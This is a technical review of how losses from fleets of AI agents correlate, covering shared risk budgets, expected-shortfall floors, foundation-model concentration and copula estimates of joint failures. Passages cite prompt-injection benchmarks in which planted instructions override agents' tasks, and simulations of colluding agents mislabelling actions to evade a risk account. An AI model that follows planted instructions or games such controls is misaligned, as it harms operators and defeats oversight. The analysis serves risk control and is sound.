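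The expected number of orders is about 24 outside the alert and 125 during it. At roughly $4,000 of unrecovered loss per order, they would lose about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. Losses averaged that amount with per-agent checks alone, which approved every order and overdrew in all 300 runs. With the account, none of the 300 runs overdrew, and losses averaged 0.48 of the tolerance. This ratio is 25 cents divided by 52 cents, because a full account has charged $250,000 for orders that lose less than half of that on average.

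With per-agent checks alone, losses grew in proportion to the fleet, reaching 9.7 times the tolerance with two hundred agents and 48 times with a thousand. These multiples follow almost directly from holding the tolerance fixed while demand grows, so they are not estimates of the harm real fleets do. The running account kept losses near 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size.

A circuit breaker, which halts the fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance, would be simpler to run because it needs no prices. When it could observe losses instantly, they ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When losses became visible fifty steps late, as long as the alert lasted, they ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no shared control.

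### The work it refuses

With a budget equal to the tolerance, the account let through all routine orders before the alert but only 14% of orders during it. Some of the refused orders were presumably good ones, since buying before a price rise is often sensible. The account also stayed full after the alert, so it refused ordinary orders until the next period began. Mohammadi proposes letting a human authority approve a limited number of exceptions under a separate, logged allowance. With fifty exceptions per period, the fleet completed 93% of its orders after the alert, with $75,000 in additional approved exposure.

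One badly behaved workflow can use up the budget it shares with other workflows. In the simulation, this cut the other workflows' throughput to 48%, and limiting the badly behaved workflow to 60% of the budget raised their throughput to 89%.

A full account loses only 0.48 of the tolerance on average. Setting the budget at twice the tolerance to allow more work would raise this to 0.96, leaving almost no margin for bad luck, and up to 33% of runs overdrew at that setting. Charging actions by type is a better way to get more work done. On a mixture of refundable and final orders, it allowed 1.8 times as much work by value as a cap on face value, though the advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

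The length of the budget period also matters. An account that renewed its budget each period let through 72% of a harmful campaign spread over three periods, so a daily budget needs a longer-term budget alongside it.

### Declared charges and realised losses

The account keeps declared charges within the budget as long as the runtime attributes each action to the right owner, keeps one consistent balance and counts each reservation once. Whether it also bounds realised losses depends on the prices.

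When Mohammadi halved the charges, the fleet overdrew in 32% of runs, although the account showed nothing wrong. Doubling the budget gave almost the same rate, 33%, as expected, because either change lets through twice as many orders. Charges that are too high are much easier to notice. At four times the right charge, the fleet could carry out only 5% of the work it proposed, and someone would complain. When the right charge is uncertain, it is therefore safer to set it too high.

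Dishonest agents can also try to manipulate the prices. Splitting a large action into small ones gains them little, because the charges still add up. Mislabelling actions is more dangerous. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, the fleet overdrew in 77% of runs. Mohammadi's design has a trusted registry classify each action from the tool and service it calls, and charges anything the registry can't identify at the highest matching price. The company then also has to trust the people who write and audit the registry.

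An honest fleet can have the same problem. In another test, the price alert also lowered the average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if suppliers flooded with orders stopped accepting cancellations. Orders then lost an average of 75 cents on the dollar, but the account still charged 52 cents. It overdrew in 59% of runs, while its own balance showed no breach. A full account has admitted about $480,000 of orders. If only orders placed during the alert recover badly, the account overdraws on average once they make up slightly more than half of that value. Runs in which routine orders had already used much of the budget would therefore have been safer.

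The operator could raise prices in response to the alert, but it would have to act very quickly. With a delay of five steps, the fleet still overdrew in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten steps, the new prices made no difference. During the alert, the agents propose about $40,000 of orders per step, enough to fill an empty account in about twelve steps.

### Why separate quantiles do not bound the total

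Even if each charge is correct, the sum can misstate the total risk, because value-at-risk (VaR) is not subadditive. The sum is too high in the simulation's ordinary case, where a full account holds about thirty orders with charges totaling $250,000. Their combined 95% VaR is only about $140,000, because good and bad recoveries largely offset one another.

The sum is too low for rare, all-or-nothing failures like those of the hundred agents. Each agent has a 99% VaR of 0, so an account that charged by 99% VaR would let all of them act without any charge. This case never arises in the simulation, because every order leaves some loss.

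Mohammadi notes that the account would also work with other risk measures and that ES is coherent. With ES, the charge for each of the hundred agents would be 1 instead of 0. ES charges bound the total if the operator fixes the list of actions and the charge for each one in advance. But in a running account, each charge depends on what has happened so far, and ES also has a weakness in that case.

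The example of the operator who tossed a coin each morning to choose between two agents shows why. Each agent has an ES of 1, so whichever one the coin picks fits within an account's budget of 1, but the fleet's ES before the toss is 1.25. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a series of one-period ES calculations is not automatically consistent over time.

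Chen's solution is to keep quantiles but add up their failure probabilities as well as the charges. Let $\ell_t$ be the loss from action $t$ and $c_t$ its charge. If

$$P(\ell_t \le c_t \mid \text{history}) \ge 1-\alpha_t \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t \alpha_t \le \alpha,$$

then

$$P\Big(\sum_t \ell_t \le \sum_t c_t\Big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

If the total loss exceeds the total charge, at least one loss must exceed its own charge. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most $\alpha$, however the losses depend on one another.

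This guarantee reduces the amount of work the account can admit. If thirty orders are each priced at the 95% level, their failure probabilities add up to 150%, which guarantees nothing. To be 95% sure about all thirty, the account would have to price each one at about the 99.8% level. That would raise the price from 52 to 74 cents on the dollar, so the account would admit about $340,000 of orders instead of $480,000.

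The running account also requires each charge to be correct given everything known at the time, including the alert. When the alert lowers recovery, the average loss is 75 cents, so a charge of 74 cents based on ordinary days would be too low. Adding up the failure probabilities handles dependence between correctly charged losses, but it can't correct a charge that leaves out the common shock.

### Charging the chance of a catastrophe

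Because some harms can't sensibly be priced, Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, charges probabilities instead of amounts. The operator chooses the largest acceptable chance $\delta$ of any catastrophe, say 1%. The account then charges each irreversible action its probability of causing one, given everything known when the account approves it. If the total charged never exceeds $\delta$, the chance of any catastrophe is at most $\delta$, however the actions depend on one another.

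Wang's account charges an agent when it receives permission to act, not when another agent starts it. Agents in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they can't cause the harm in question, can explore without using the budget. In a synthetic test with a budget of 5% and a charge of 1%, charging for every new agent limited the fleet to five candidate solutions. When only the chosen candidate was charged for, the best number of candidates was fourteen, and the net value was 5.75% higher.

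A shared account is especially useful when agents can pass their authority on to other agents. In a simple model without an account, each agent with authority causes a catastrophe with probability 0.5%. If each agent passes its authority to 0.6 others on average, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.23%. If the average is 1.4, the chance is 51.86%, and making every agent five hundred times safer lowers it only to 51.10%, because the chain of agents may never end. An account that later agents in the chain draw on but can't copy stops the chain when the budget runs out.

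The probabilities are no easier to get right than the prices. Suppose half of all requests are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing harm. A monitor that assigns 1% to every request is right on average, but if agents forward only the risky requests, the account charges half of what it should.

Another problem is that the account counts a defect shared by many agents more than once. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance of a defect that would make every agent's action catastrophic. If the account approves actions faster than their results arrive, it has to charge at least 0.2% for each, and a budget of 1% runs out after five actions. But the defect adds only 0.2% to the chance of a catastrophe, however many agents act. This overcounting is safe, but it may make the account refuse a lot of useful work.

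### Budgets for one workflow or one system

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a shared budget to the steps of a single workflow. Before each step, the software samples several possible outputs, scores the harm of each, and averages the worst scores, with more weight on the very worst. The step goes ahead if this tail risk is no higher than the remaining budget, and the workflow then stops if the two are equal. If the tail risk is higher, the software rejects the step and tries alternatives. After repeated failures, it returns a fixed safe reply.

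In tests on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, direct attacks still succeeded 48% of the time with the budget, compared with 81% without it. Performance on harmless tasks stayed at about 95%. The amounts charged against the budget are scores from rules and a language model, not measured losses.

The budget also doesn't bound the tail risk of the whole workflow, because after each step the software deducts the step's actual score rather than its tail risk. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 100 and otherwise causes none, the budget is 25, and the measure is 95% ES. Each step has an ES of 20 and passes. A harmless step leaves the budget unchanged, so the next step is checked against the full 25. Over ten steps the chance of harm rises to 9.6%, and the workflow's ES is 100, four times the budget.

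*CENTRY* adds up separate budgets for a system's data, hardware and models, and doesn't charge individual actions. It defines risk as expected harm, estimates each component's risk from the system's observed behaviour, and changes a component that seems to exceed its share, for example by switching to a safer model. Its guarantee for a limited period also relies on adding up failure probabilities. For all three components to stay within budget for 100 steps with 95% probability, each may have at most a 0.017% chance of exceeding its budget at any step, which would be very hard to verify from behaviour. To account for harm from interactions between components, *CENTRY* adds a fixed allowance to the total budget, so the operator has to know a limit on that harm beforehand.

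### Evidence from agent traces

The purchasing simulation assumes that a shared trigger makes agents act alike. To test this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 runs from two public benchmarks: τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers, and AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in material that agents read. Actions with outside effects, such as payments, deletions and messages, made up 22% of tool calls. A single run usually had few of these actions, and they came near the end, so a limit on one agent's rate of action would rarely have been triggered.

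The pattern across runs was very different. For 165 τ-bench tasks with at least three trials each, Mohammadi treated each task's trials as a small fleet facing the same situation and compared their actions with randomly reshuffled data. The trials agreed more than expected by chance, by up to 198 standard deviations. In AgentDojo, 35 planted instructions each appeared in at least 20 runs. The 84% average mentioned earlier for agents taking the same outside action comes from these instructions, and the figure for the least effective one was 48%.

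Mohammadi concludes that agents' actions are usually correlated. The τ-bench result only weakly supports this, because the trials repeat the same task, and if a customer is owed a refund, every competent agent should issue one. Agents in a real fleet mostly work on different tasks. The AgentDojo result is closer to a common shock, since one instruction overrode many different tasks, but the testers planted that instruction.

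The traces support the simulation's assumption that agents act together, but they provide no evidence on whether recovery gets worse when they do, because neither benchmark records how much of a loss the company could have recovered. In the simulation, worse recovery made the account overdraw in 59% of runs.

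## The view that the shared cause must be removed

A running account can block actions once a fleet starts to misbehave, but it doesn't remove whatever made the agents act alike. Nagaraj and Lee argue that an operator has to deal with that cause beforehand. Many agents run on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build different products. A fault in that model is a common shock, and neither a larger fleet nor better monitoring reduces it. Two theorems support the argument, one about harm in general and one about irreversible harm.

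### A risk that does not average out

In the first theorem, the harm of agent $i$ over a period has two parts:

$$L_i = a_i M S + \xi_i .$$

Here $S$ equals 1 if the common shock occurs, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. $M$ is the harm that the shock does to a typical agent, and $a_i$ is how strongly it hits agent $i$, scaled so that the $a_i$ average 1. The noise $\xi_i$ is harm from agent $i$'s own errors. It has mean $\mu$ and is independent of the shock and of the other agents' noise.

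In a fleet of $n$ agents, the average harm per agent is $L/n$. As $n$ grows, the noise averages out to $\mu$, so $L/n$ approaches $MS + \mu$. This quantity has only two values: $M + \mu$ with probability $p$, and $\mu$ otherwise. Suppose the shock is no more likely than the tail is wide, so that $p \le 1-\alpha$. The worst $1-\alpha$ of cases then include every shock, and $S$ averages $p/(1-\alpha)$ over them. Hence

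$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L/n) \;\to\; \frac{M p}{1-\alpha} + \mu .$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 95\%$, the shock occurs in a fifth of the worst 5% of cases, so it contributes $0.2M$ to the ES, compared with $0.01M$ to the mean. Nagaraj and Lee call the limit a floor because adding agents never takes the average below it. Without a shock, the ES would fall to the mean, $\mu$.

A fleet of a hundred agents is already close to the floor. In the mixed case with a 0.2% chance of a shock, its 99% ES was about 23, or 0.23 per agent. A much larger fleet of the same kind would lower the per-agent figure only to about 0.21.

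Sharing a model doesn't remove all the benefit of pooling, though. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, covering financial harm at the 99% level required $2,245 for an agent on its own and $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents. When all 256 agents shared one model, it required $782 per agent, about five times the amount for independent agents but only about a third of the amount for a single agent.

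### The same result in credit risk

Vasicek and Gordy established the corresponding result for loans. In their single-factor credit model, borrower $i$ defaults when

$$\sqrt{r}\,F + \sqrt{1-r}\;\varepsilon_i < \Phi^{-1}(\pi).$$

$F$ stands for the state of the economy and $\varepsilon_i$ for the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is $\Phi$. The overall probability of default is $\pi$, and $r$ sets how much the economy matters. Once $F$ is known, borrowers default independently, so in a very large portfolio the share that defaults is almost exactly

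$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \sqrt{r}\,F}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right).$$

This expression still depends on $F$, but the borrowers' own luck has averaged out. Regulators use the model to set how much capital banks must hold against loans, at the 99.9% point of the loss distribution.

Nagaraj and Lee use the same model for attacks on agents, with $\pi = 3\%$ and $r = 0.55$. In a very large fleet with these values, attackers trigger 3% of agents on average but at least 41% in the worst 1% of cases. This model is more realistic than one in which a shock either hits every agent or doesn't happen, and it leads to the same conclusion.

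A bank holds capital against a bad $F$ because it can't opt out of the economy. But the operator of a fleet chose the shared model and can change it, so removing the shared cause is at least an option.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The second theorem concerns irreversible harm, such as a deleted production database or a large transfer that no bank will return. A share $g$ of the fleet is exposed to the common shock. An exposed agent does irreversible harm of size $\theta$ with probability $\varphi$ if the shock occurs, and with a smaller probability $\varphi_0$ if it doesn't. The other agents always have the smaller probability. Prevention of strength $c$, between 0 and 1, removes that fraction of the extra probability $\varphi - \varphi_0$, for example by taking a permission away. As the fleet grows, the ES of average irreversible harm approaches

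$$\theta\varphi_0 + \theta\, g\,(1-c)\,(\varphi-\varphi_0)\,\frac{p}{1-\alpha}.$$

The derivation is the same as before, with $\theta g(1-c)(\varphi-\varphi_0)$ in place of $M$. Neither the number of agents nor the quality of monitoring appears in the formula. An operator can lower the second term only through $g$ or $c$, and the two work equally well because the term depends on them only through the product $g(1-c)$.

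Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with $\theta = 1$, $\varphi = 0.5$, $\varphi_0 = 0.01$, $p = 3\%$ and $\alpha = 95\%$, which give a floor of 0.304 per agent. Halving the exposed share or applying prevention of strength one half lowers the floor to 0.157, and doing both lowers it to about 0.084.

Reducing $g$ doesn't always require a second model. An operator running a fleet of coding agents can install a model update on a few agents first, and on the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If the update has a fault that appears during this trial, only those few agents are exposed to it. This takes little extra work, but it doesn't protect against a fault that stays hidden until some later event triggers it.

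### Limiting dependence on one model

On this view, supervisors should limit reliance on any single foundation model before anything goes wrong. Nagaraj and Lee propose caps on concentration and a charge that rises with it, modelled on the extra capital that the largest global banks must hold. Since no reserve can undo irreversible harm, the charge makes sense mainly as a way to discourage firms from adopting the most popular model.

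They also want regulators to treat a foundation-model provider that serves many financial firms as a critical third party, a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. They write that no regime had done this as of August 2026. Reed and colleagues expect Britain to designate the major AI providers once financial firms depend on them heavily enough. A designated supplier has to assess itself every year, test itself against adverse scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. These duties may make a shock less likely, but they don't reduce the number of agents exposed to it. Reed and colleagues also doubt that regulators have the expertise to find system-wide risks in what firms report. They suggest that the AI providers might have to do this analysis. Companies that profit from concentration would then be judging its risks.

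*Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026), a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, makes a related argument about finance. Only a handful of firms have the computing power, data and talent to build a frontier model, so most banks will probably end up using the same few models. They will then see the same risk at the same time and act on it together. If they all sell, there is nobody to buy, and prices fall further than the news warrants. Human traders help steady the market because they differ more from one another.

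Danielsson adds that supervisors are joining the same monoculture because their own models generally can't match frontier models. A supervisor's job includes finding dangers that no single firm can see. If the supervisor and the banks use the same model, they miss the same dangers, and everyone may take their agreement as evidence that all is well. Trust in the models is also likely to be highest after a long calm, although they have learned least about rare and extreme events. Danielsson supports this with reasoning, not measurements, but the point about supervisors fills a gap in the theorems, which treat monitoring as useless against irreversible harm but don't address whether the monitors share the fault.

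Firms are unlikely to diversify enough on their own. A company that picks the most capable model gets all the benefit, while the added risk from making the population of agents more alike falls mostly on others. This is a reason to regulate markets with many operators, but a company that runs its own fleet bears much of the joint harm and so already has some incentive to limit it.

### Several models instead of one

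In the second theorem, agents outside the exposed share $g$ face no common shock at all. Moving half the fleet to a second model to reduce $g$ does not meet this condition, because those agents are then exposed to the second model's faults.

In the numerical example above, suppose the second model also has a 3% chance of a shock, independent of the first. With two models, halving $g$ lowers the floor from 0.304 to only about 0.26, rather than the expected 0.157.

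With a 1% shock, splitting the fleet does not lower the 95% ES. At least one model fails in 1.99% of cases, as in the earlier two-model fleet, so every failure still lies within the worst 5%. The shock term is then the mean harm from shocks divided by 5%, and splitting the fleet leaves that mean at $0.01M$. The table gives the shock term for a very large fleet divided equally among models that each fail independently with probability 1%.

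| Number of models | Shock term, 95% ES | Shock term, 99% ES | Average harm per agent when one model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.2M$ | $M$ | $M$ |
| 2 | $0.2M$ | about $0.51M$ | $0.5M$ |
| 5 | $0.2M$ | about $0.22M$ | $0.2M$ |
| 10 | about $0.11M$ | about $0.14M$ | $0.1M$ |

A defender of the view can answer that 95% is too low a level for judging catastrophes. With five models, the failure of one causes a fifth of the loss that the failure of a single shared model would, and a company might survive the smaller loss but not the larger one. This is a good answer, but the case for several models then depends on which losses the operator most wants to avoid.

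The table also assumes that different models fail independently, and there is growing evidence that they don't. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. For each model they removed the part of its trades explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then correlated what was left. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between models and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one model's remaining behaviour, the average over $N$ models has variance

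$$\frac{(1-\bar\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \bar\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

The second term is another floor. It was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model, even though the models came from several companies.

Pairs of more capable models were also more strongly correlated, but having the same developer made no significant difference. The sample is small, since all 21 pairs come from the same seven models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models made more similar errors when they shared a provider or an architecture, or were similar in size. Even after accounting for these factors, more accurate models made more similar errors. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

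A second provider therefore probably helps, but by less than the table suggests, and least among the best models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models brought less than half the gain expected if the models were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that a count of providers may overstate how diverse a system is, and recommends measuring how the models behave. A cap on any one provider's share would not address correlated failures across providers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) lists the failure of one dominant model and the synchronised failure of several as separate kinds of systemic risk.

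Agents on different models can also share a cause outside the models. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues showed every agent commentary that falsely claimed the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When language models made all the trades except the market maker's, prices strayed from true value five to seven times as far as with random traders alone. Each simulated market used only one model, but agents on different models would have seen the same commentary. Agents can also create common risk by reacting to one another, so removing the shared cause may mean removing several causes, including some that nobody has identified.

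### A limit on the total

The first theorem is about harm per agent. Total harm is $n$ times as large, so an operator can still bound it by limiting the number of agents or the harm each can do. Per-agent limits work this way and don't require a second model.

Suppose a shock has a 1% probability and would make each agent lose $10,000, while ordinary errors cost an average of $100 per agent. For a large fleet, the floor at the 95% level is $0.2 \times 10{,}000 + 100 = 2{,}100$ dollars per agent, so a shared budget of $210,000 allows about a hundred agents. Halving each agent's spending cap would also halve its loss in a shock, and the same budget would then allow about 190 agents. The theorem rules out only making each agent safer by enlarging the fleet.

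The choice of ES level also matters here. The 95% ES averages the day of a shock with four harmless days, so the hundred agents can stay within the budget and still lose about $1 million on that day, nearly five times the budget. At the 99% level, the floor is $10,100 per agent, and the same budget allows only about twenty agents.

Nagaraj and Lee can reply that a company can make someone responsible for the total harm across its own fleet. But nobody has that role across a thousand companies using one model, and their joint harm can grow while each stays within its own limit. This is a strong reason for a regulator to take an interest in concentration, though Nagaraj and Lee can also reply that the regulator could limit what each company's agents may do.

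The other reply is that an attacker who finds a flaw in a shared model gains more when more agents use it, while the attack costs about the same. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of the decision to attack, the probability of an attack rises in proportion to the size of the fleet until it reaches 1. Doubling the fleet then doubles the shock term per agent and quadruples it for the whole fleet, until shocks are common enough to fill the whole tail. A limit calculated with a fixed $p$ would therefore be too loose for a growing fleet. The exact proportion depends on a simple assumption about the attacker's costs, but it is plausible that a larger fleet makes an attack more likely whenever the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible.

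### Approval before the action

Like the single-agent result, the second theorem assumes that detection cannot help, because it defines detective controls as those that act after the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review stops such an action with probability $q$, the single-agent bound is multiplied by $1-q$.

In the single-agent example, irreversible transfers have a 99% expected shortfall of about $148,000 under the worst assumptions considered, and the limit is $2,500. If review is equally good at stopping transfers of every size, it has to stop about 98.3% of them to meet the limit. That is demanding, but it isn't obviously out of reach for two-person approval.

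Someone who holds this view can reply that such approval is prevention, because the agent can't complete the transfer alone. Nagaraj and Lee classify mandatory human sign-off this way in their medical triage example. The theorem then still holds, but it is less informative, because it means only that nobody can stop an action after it has become irreversible.

In practice, the outcome depends on whether an action waits for approval. Suppose a team can check fifty transfers a day, and a shock produces five hundred. If transfers go ahead unless somebody objects, at least 450 go through unchecked. If they wait for approval, the same overload causes a delay but no loss. The theorem is a good argument for making irreversible actions wait, but not for abandoning review.

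Relying on automated reviewers requires more caution. If a company uses many AI monitors built on one foundation model, the formula for the correlated traders also applies to the monitors' errors, and adding monitors never brings the variance below $\bar\rho\sigma^2$. A shock that corrupts the agents' judgement may corrupt their monitors' judgement too, so a 98.3% success rate measured on ordinary days would be weak evidence of how well the monitors work on the day of the shock.

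### What prevention costs

Nagaraj and Lee can fairly answer the objection that their parameters are only illustrative by saying that the result doesn't depend on the values, since the ES floor exceeds the mean whenever $p$ is above 0. They can also say that removing a dangerous permission lowers the harm whatever $p$ is, so an operator who can't estimate $p$ can still do it. But how much an operator should give up to lower the harm does depend on $p$. If the shock's probability is 0.01% rather than 1%, it adds only $0.002M$ to the 95% ES.

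Suppose a thousand agents are each allowed to make $50,000 transfers, and this permission makes each agent's work worth $100 more a day. Each day there is a 0.1% chance of a shock that makes half of them send an unrecoverable transfer to the wrong place. Removing the permission gives up $100,000 of work a day and avoids an expected daily loss of $25,000, so keeping it is better on average. But a shock would cost $25 million, and a company that couldn't survive that loss should remove the permission anyway.

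The choice is often less stark because the work can be done another way. Nagaraj and Lee suggest routing large, irreversible transfers through a separate process that no agent controls. The company then pays for staff time and delay instead of losing the whole $100 per agent.

Changing the model has a different drawback. If the alternative is less capable, the agents that use it make more mistakes every day in return for protection against a rare event. Danielsson notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the most capable models, so the loss of capability may be modest. But developers train them on much the same data, so they may not provide much independence.

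Some of the value of a shared model also comes from agreement among the agents that use it. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, when the trading agents had accurate information, prices followed true value more closely as more of them used the same model. A rule that forced traders to use different models would reduce this benefit on ordinary days.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes measures milder than removal, including stress tests in which many models receive the same false signal, and capital surcharges for models that behave very similarly. Firms could then keep a popular model if it is worth the surcharge. To set the surcharge, though, a regulator would need to estimate how likely the models are to fail together.

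## Can the joint tail be estimated from observed failures?

A surcharge on similar models, an Euler contribution and the amount deducted for an action in a running account all depend on an estimate of how often many agents do harm at once and how much harm they do. The most direct method is to add up the fleet's harm each day and average the worst days, but a year of records contains too few such days, and the operator has probably changed the fleet by the end of the year.

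Statisticians therefore often build the joint distribution from the distribution of each agent's own harm and the dependence between agents. Pooling the records of similar agents helps much more with estimating the first than the second.

### Copulas and tail dependence

A copula is a function that describes how several random quantities depend on one another, apart from their separate distributions. To separate the two, one replaces each harm by its percentile among that agent's own harms, which puts a refund agent and a coding agent on the same scale from 0 to 1. As Garcin and Nicolas (2021), in *Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient*, explain, a theorem by Sklar guarantees that this works. If two agents have continuous harms with distribution functions $F_1$ and $F_2$, then

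$$P(L_1 \le x,\ L_2 \le y) = C\big(F_1(x), F_2(y)\big),$$

where $C$ is the copula. An operator can then improve the estimate for one agent without touching the dependence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends copulas for AI risk models because of this separation.

The tail-dependence coefficient is the limit of the chance that one harm is extreme, given that the other is:

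$$\lambda = \lim_{u\to1} P\big(L_1 > \mathrm{VaR}_u(L_1)\ \big|\ L_2 > \mathrm{VaR}_u(L_2)\big).$$

It is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents whose harms always rise and fall together. Between these extremes, it depends on the copula and not only on the correlation. The Gaussian copula, which is the dependence between normally distributed quantities, has a coefficient of 0 for any correlation below 1. Student's t copula has a second parameter, the degrees of freedom $\nu$, and a positive coefficient, for which *A Family of Quantile Dependence Coefficients* (2024) gives the formula

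$$\lambda = 2\,T_{\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $T_{\nu+1}$ is the distribution function of Student's t with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom. With $\nu = 4$ and a correlation of 0.5, $\lambda$ is about 0.25. Even with a correlation of 0 it is about 0.08, and *Investigating Extreme Dependences* concludes that no general relation holds between correlation and the dependence of extremes.

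The table shows the chance that one agent is beyond its own VaR when another is, for a correlation of 0.5.

| Copula | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 24% | 13% | 5% | 0 |
| Student's t, $\nu = 4$ | 34% | 29% | 26% | 25% |

The two copulas differ moderately at the 95% level and by a factor of five at the 99.9% level. A coefficient of 0 doesn't mean that joint extremes never happen. *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) argues that the chance of joint extremes at a finite threshold is the better guide to practical risk, and warns that the tail may look much heavier there than it is in the limit. An operator who caps the 99% ES mainly needs to know about the days beyond that level. The limit matters when the operator extrapolates to days worse than any on record.

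The choice of copula can matter a lot for a whole fleet. Nagaraj and Lee's attack model uses a Gaussian copula. With a 3% failure rate for each agent, attackers trigger at least 41% of agents in the worst 1% of cases. Switching to a Student's t copula with four degrees of freedom, with the same correlation and failure rate, raises the 41% to about 55%. In the worst 0.1% of cases, the share rises from at least 73% to at least 89%.

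Banks had a costly experience with this choice when they bundled mortgages and other loans before 2008 and sold the bundles in slices. The safest slices would lose money only if a large part of the loans defaulted. David Li proposed a Gaussian copula for joint defaults in 2000, and it became the standard way to price the slices, often with one correlation for a whole bundle. Far more loans then defaulted together than the prices allowed for. Banks had also misjudged how likely each loan was to default, so the losses can't all be blamed on the copula. But the copula seemed to fit badly, since no single correlation could match the market prices of all the slices.

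### Counting joint extremes

An operator can avoid choosing a copula by counting. Suppose two agents have run side by side for $n$ episodes. The operator marks the $k$ worst episodes for each agent, counts how many are on both lists, and divides by $k$:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{number of episodes among the } k \text{ worst for both agents}}{k}.$$

With 10,000 episodes, the worst 1% contains 100 points per agent and the worst 0.1% contains 10. Garcin and Nicolas derive a formula for this estimator's standard error. For a Clayton copula with a true coefficient of 0.25, it gives about 0.04 with 100 points and 0.13 with 10. An estimate from 10 points could therefore come out at 0 or 0.5.

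Using more points reduces this error but introduces another, because episodes further from the extreme are less informative about it. In the same example, the estimate averages about 0.28 with 100 points and 0.26 with 10. For the Gaussian copula in the table, it would average 0.13 with 100 points and 0.05 with 10, although the true coefficient is 0. Garcin and Nicolas choose $k$ to balance the two errors, but this requires assuming a copula for the tail, which the operator wanted to avoid.

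Ten thousand episodes are enough to tell the two copulas in the table apart, since the expected number of episodes on both lists at the 1% level is about 13 under one and about 29 under the other. Weaker tail dependence is harder to detect. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* treats tail-dependence coefficients up to 5% as statistically indistinguishable from 0 in its financial data. It also warns that a Student's t copula with many degrees of freedom can look Gaussian at moderate correlations.

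Many agent failures are all-or-nothing, so there are no ranks to compare, and the operator has to count how often both agents in a pair fail. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, but pooling them does not make up for a short record. A shock that hits the whole fleet causes a joint failure in every pair on the same day, and together those failures count as only one observation of a shock.

### Why pairs are not enough

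Knowing exactly how often each pair of agents fails together would still not determine the joint tail. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each fail half the time, independently. If agent 3 fails exactly when the other two have the same outcome, it also fails half the time, and its failures are independent of agent 1's and of agent 2's. All three then fail together with probability 1/4, because agent 3 fails whenever agents 1 and 2 both fail. If agent 3 instead fails exactly when the other two have different outcomes, every pair is again independent, but the three never fail together. If all three agents were fully independent, they would fail together with probability 1/8.

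Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the two extreme cases to prove that no pairwise statistic can identify how often a whole group fails together. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, the 99% expected shortfall (ES) is 3 when the whole group fails together with probability 1/4, and 2 when it never does.

The uncertainty is proportionally larger for rare failures. If three agents each fail 1% of the time and every pair is independent, all three could fail together in one case in 10,000, a hundred times as often as under full independence.

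### Sixty-seven models on the same questions

Chen then tested whether real models fail together more often than expected from how pairs of them fail. The test used 67 language models from 21 providers and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 models answered 330 of the questions, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of those (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

For comparison, Chen fitted three copulas to the rates at which models failed individually and in pairs:

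| | All 67 models wrong |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, one correlation for all pairs | 2.1% |
| Gaussian copula, a separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula, tail-dependence coefficient 0.69 | 2.6% |
| Observed | 5.2% |

The copulas predict seven to nine such questions instead of the observed 17. Choosing a copula with a heavier joint tail doesn't solve the problem, since the Clayton copula has strong tail dependence and does hardly better than the Gaussian. Chen attributes the gap to a common shock. All the models fail some of the same questions, but a copula based on pairs predicts many failures shared by fewer models instead. If so, the gap should widen as the group grows. The observed rate equaled the one-correlation prediction in random subsets of two models, as it must, and was a median of 2.5 times as high for all 67.

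Seventeen events is a small sample, and some may not be real failures. A wrong answer key, or a grading program that rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format, makes every model appear to fail at once. The best model got 83.6% right, which is surprisingly low given that current models solve far harder problems. Chen left out variants built for extended reasoning, which may partly explain the low score.

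A test on programming problems is less open to the objection about answer keys, because Chen kept only problems whose reference solution passed the same grading. All 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 problems (7.9%), about 1.7 times the rate that the Gaussian copula with separate correlations predicted. The interval for the observed rate is wide, from 2.6% to 17.6%.

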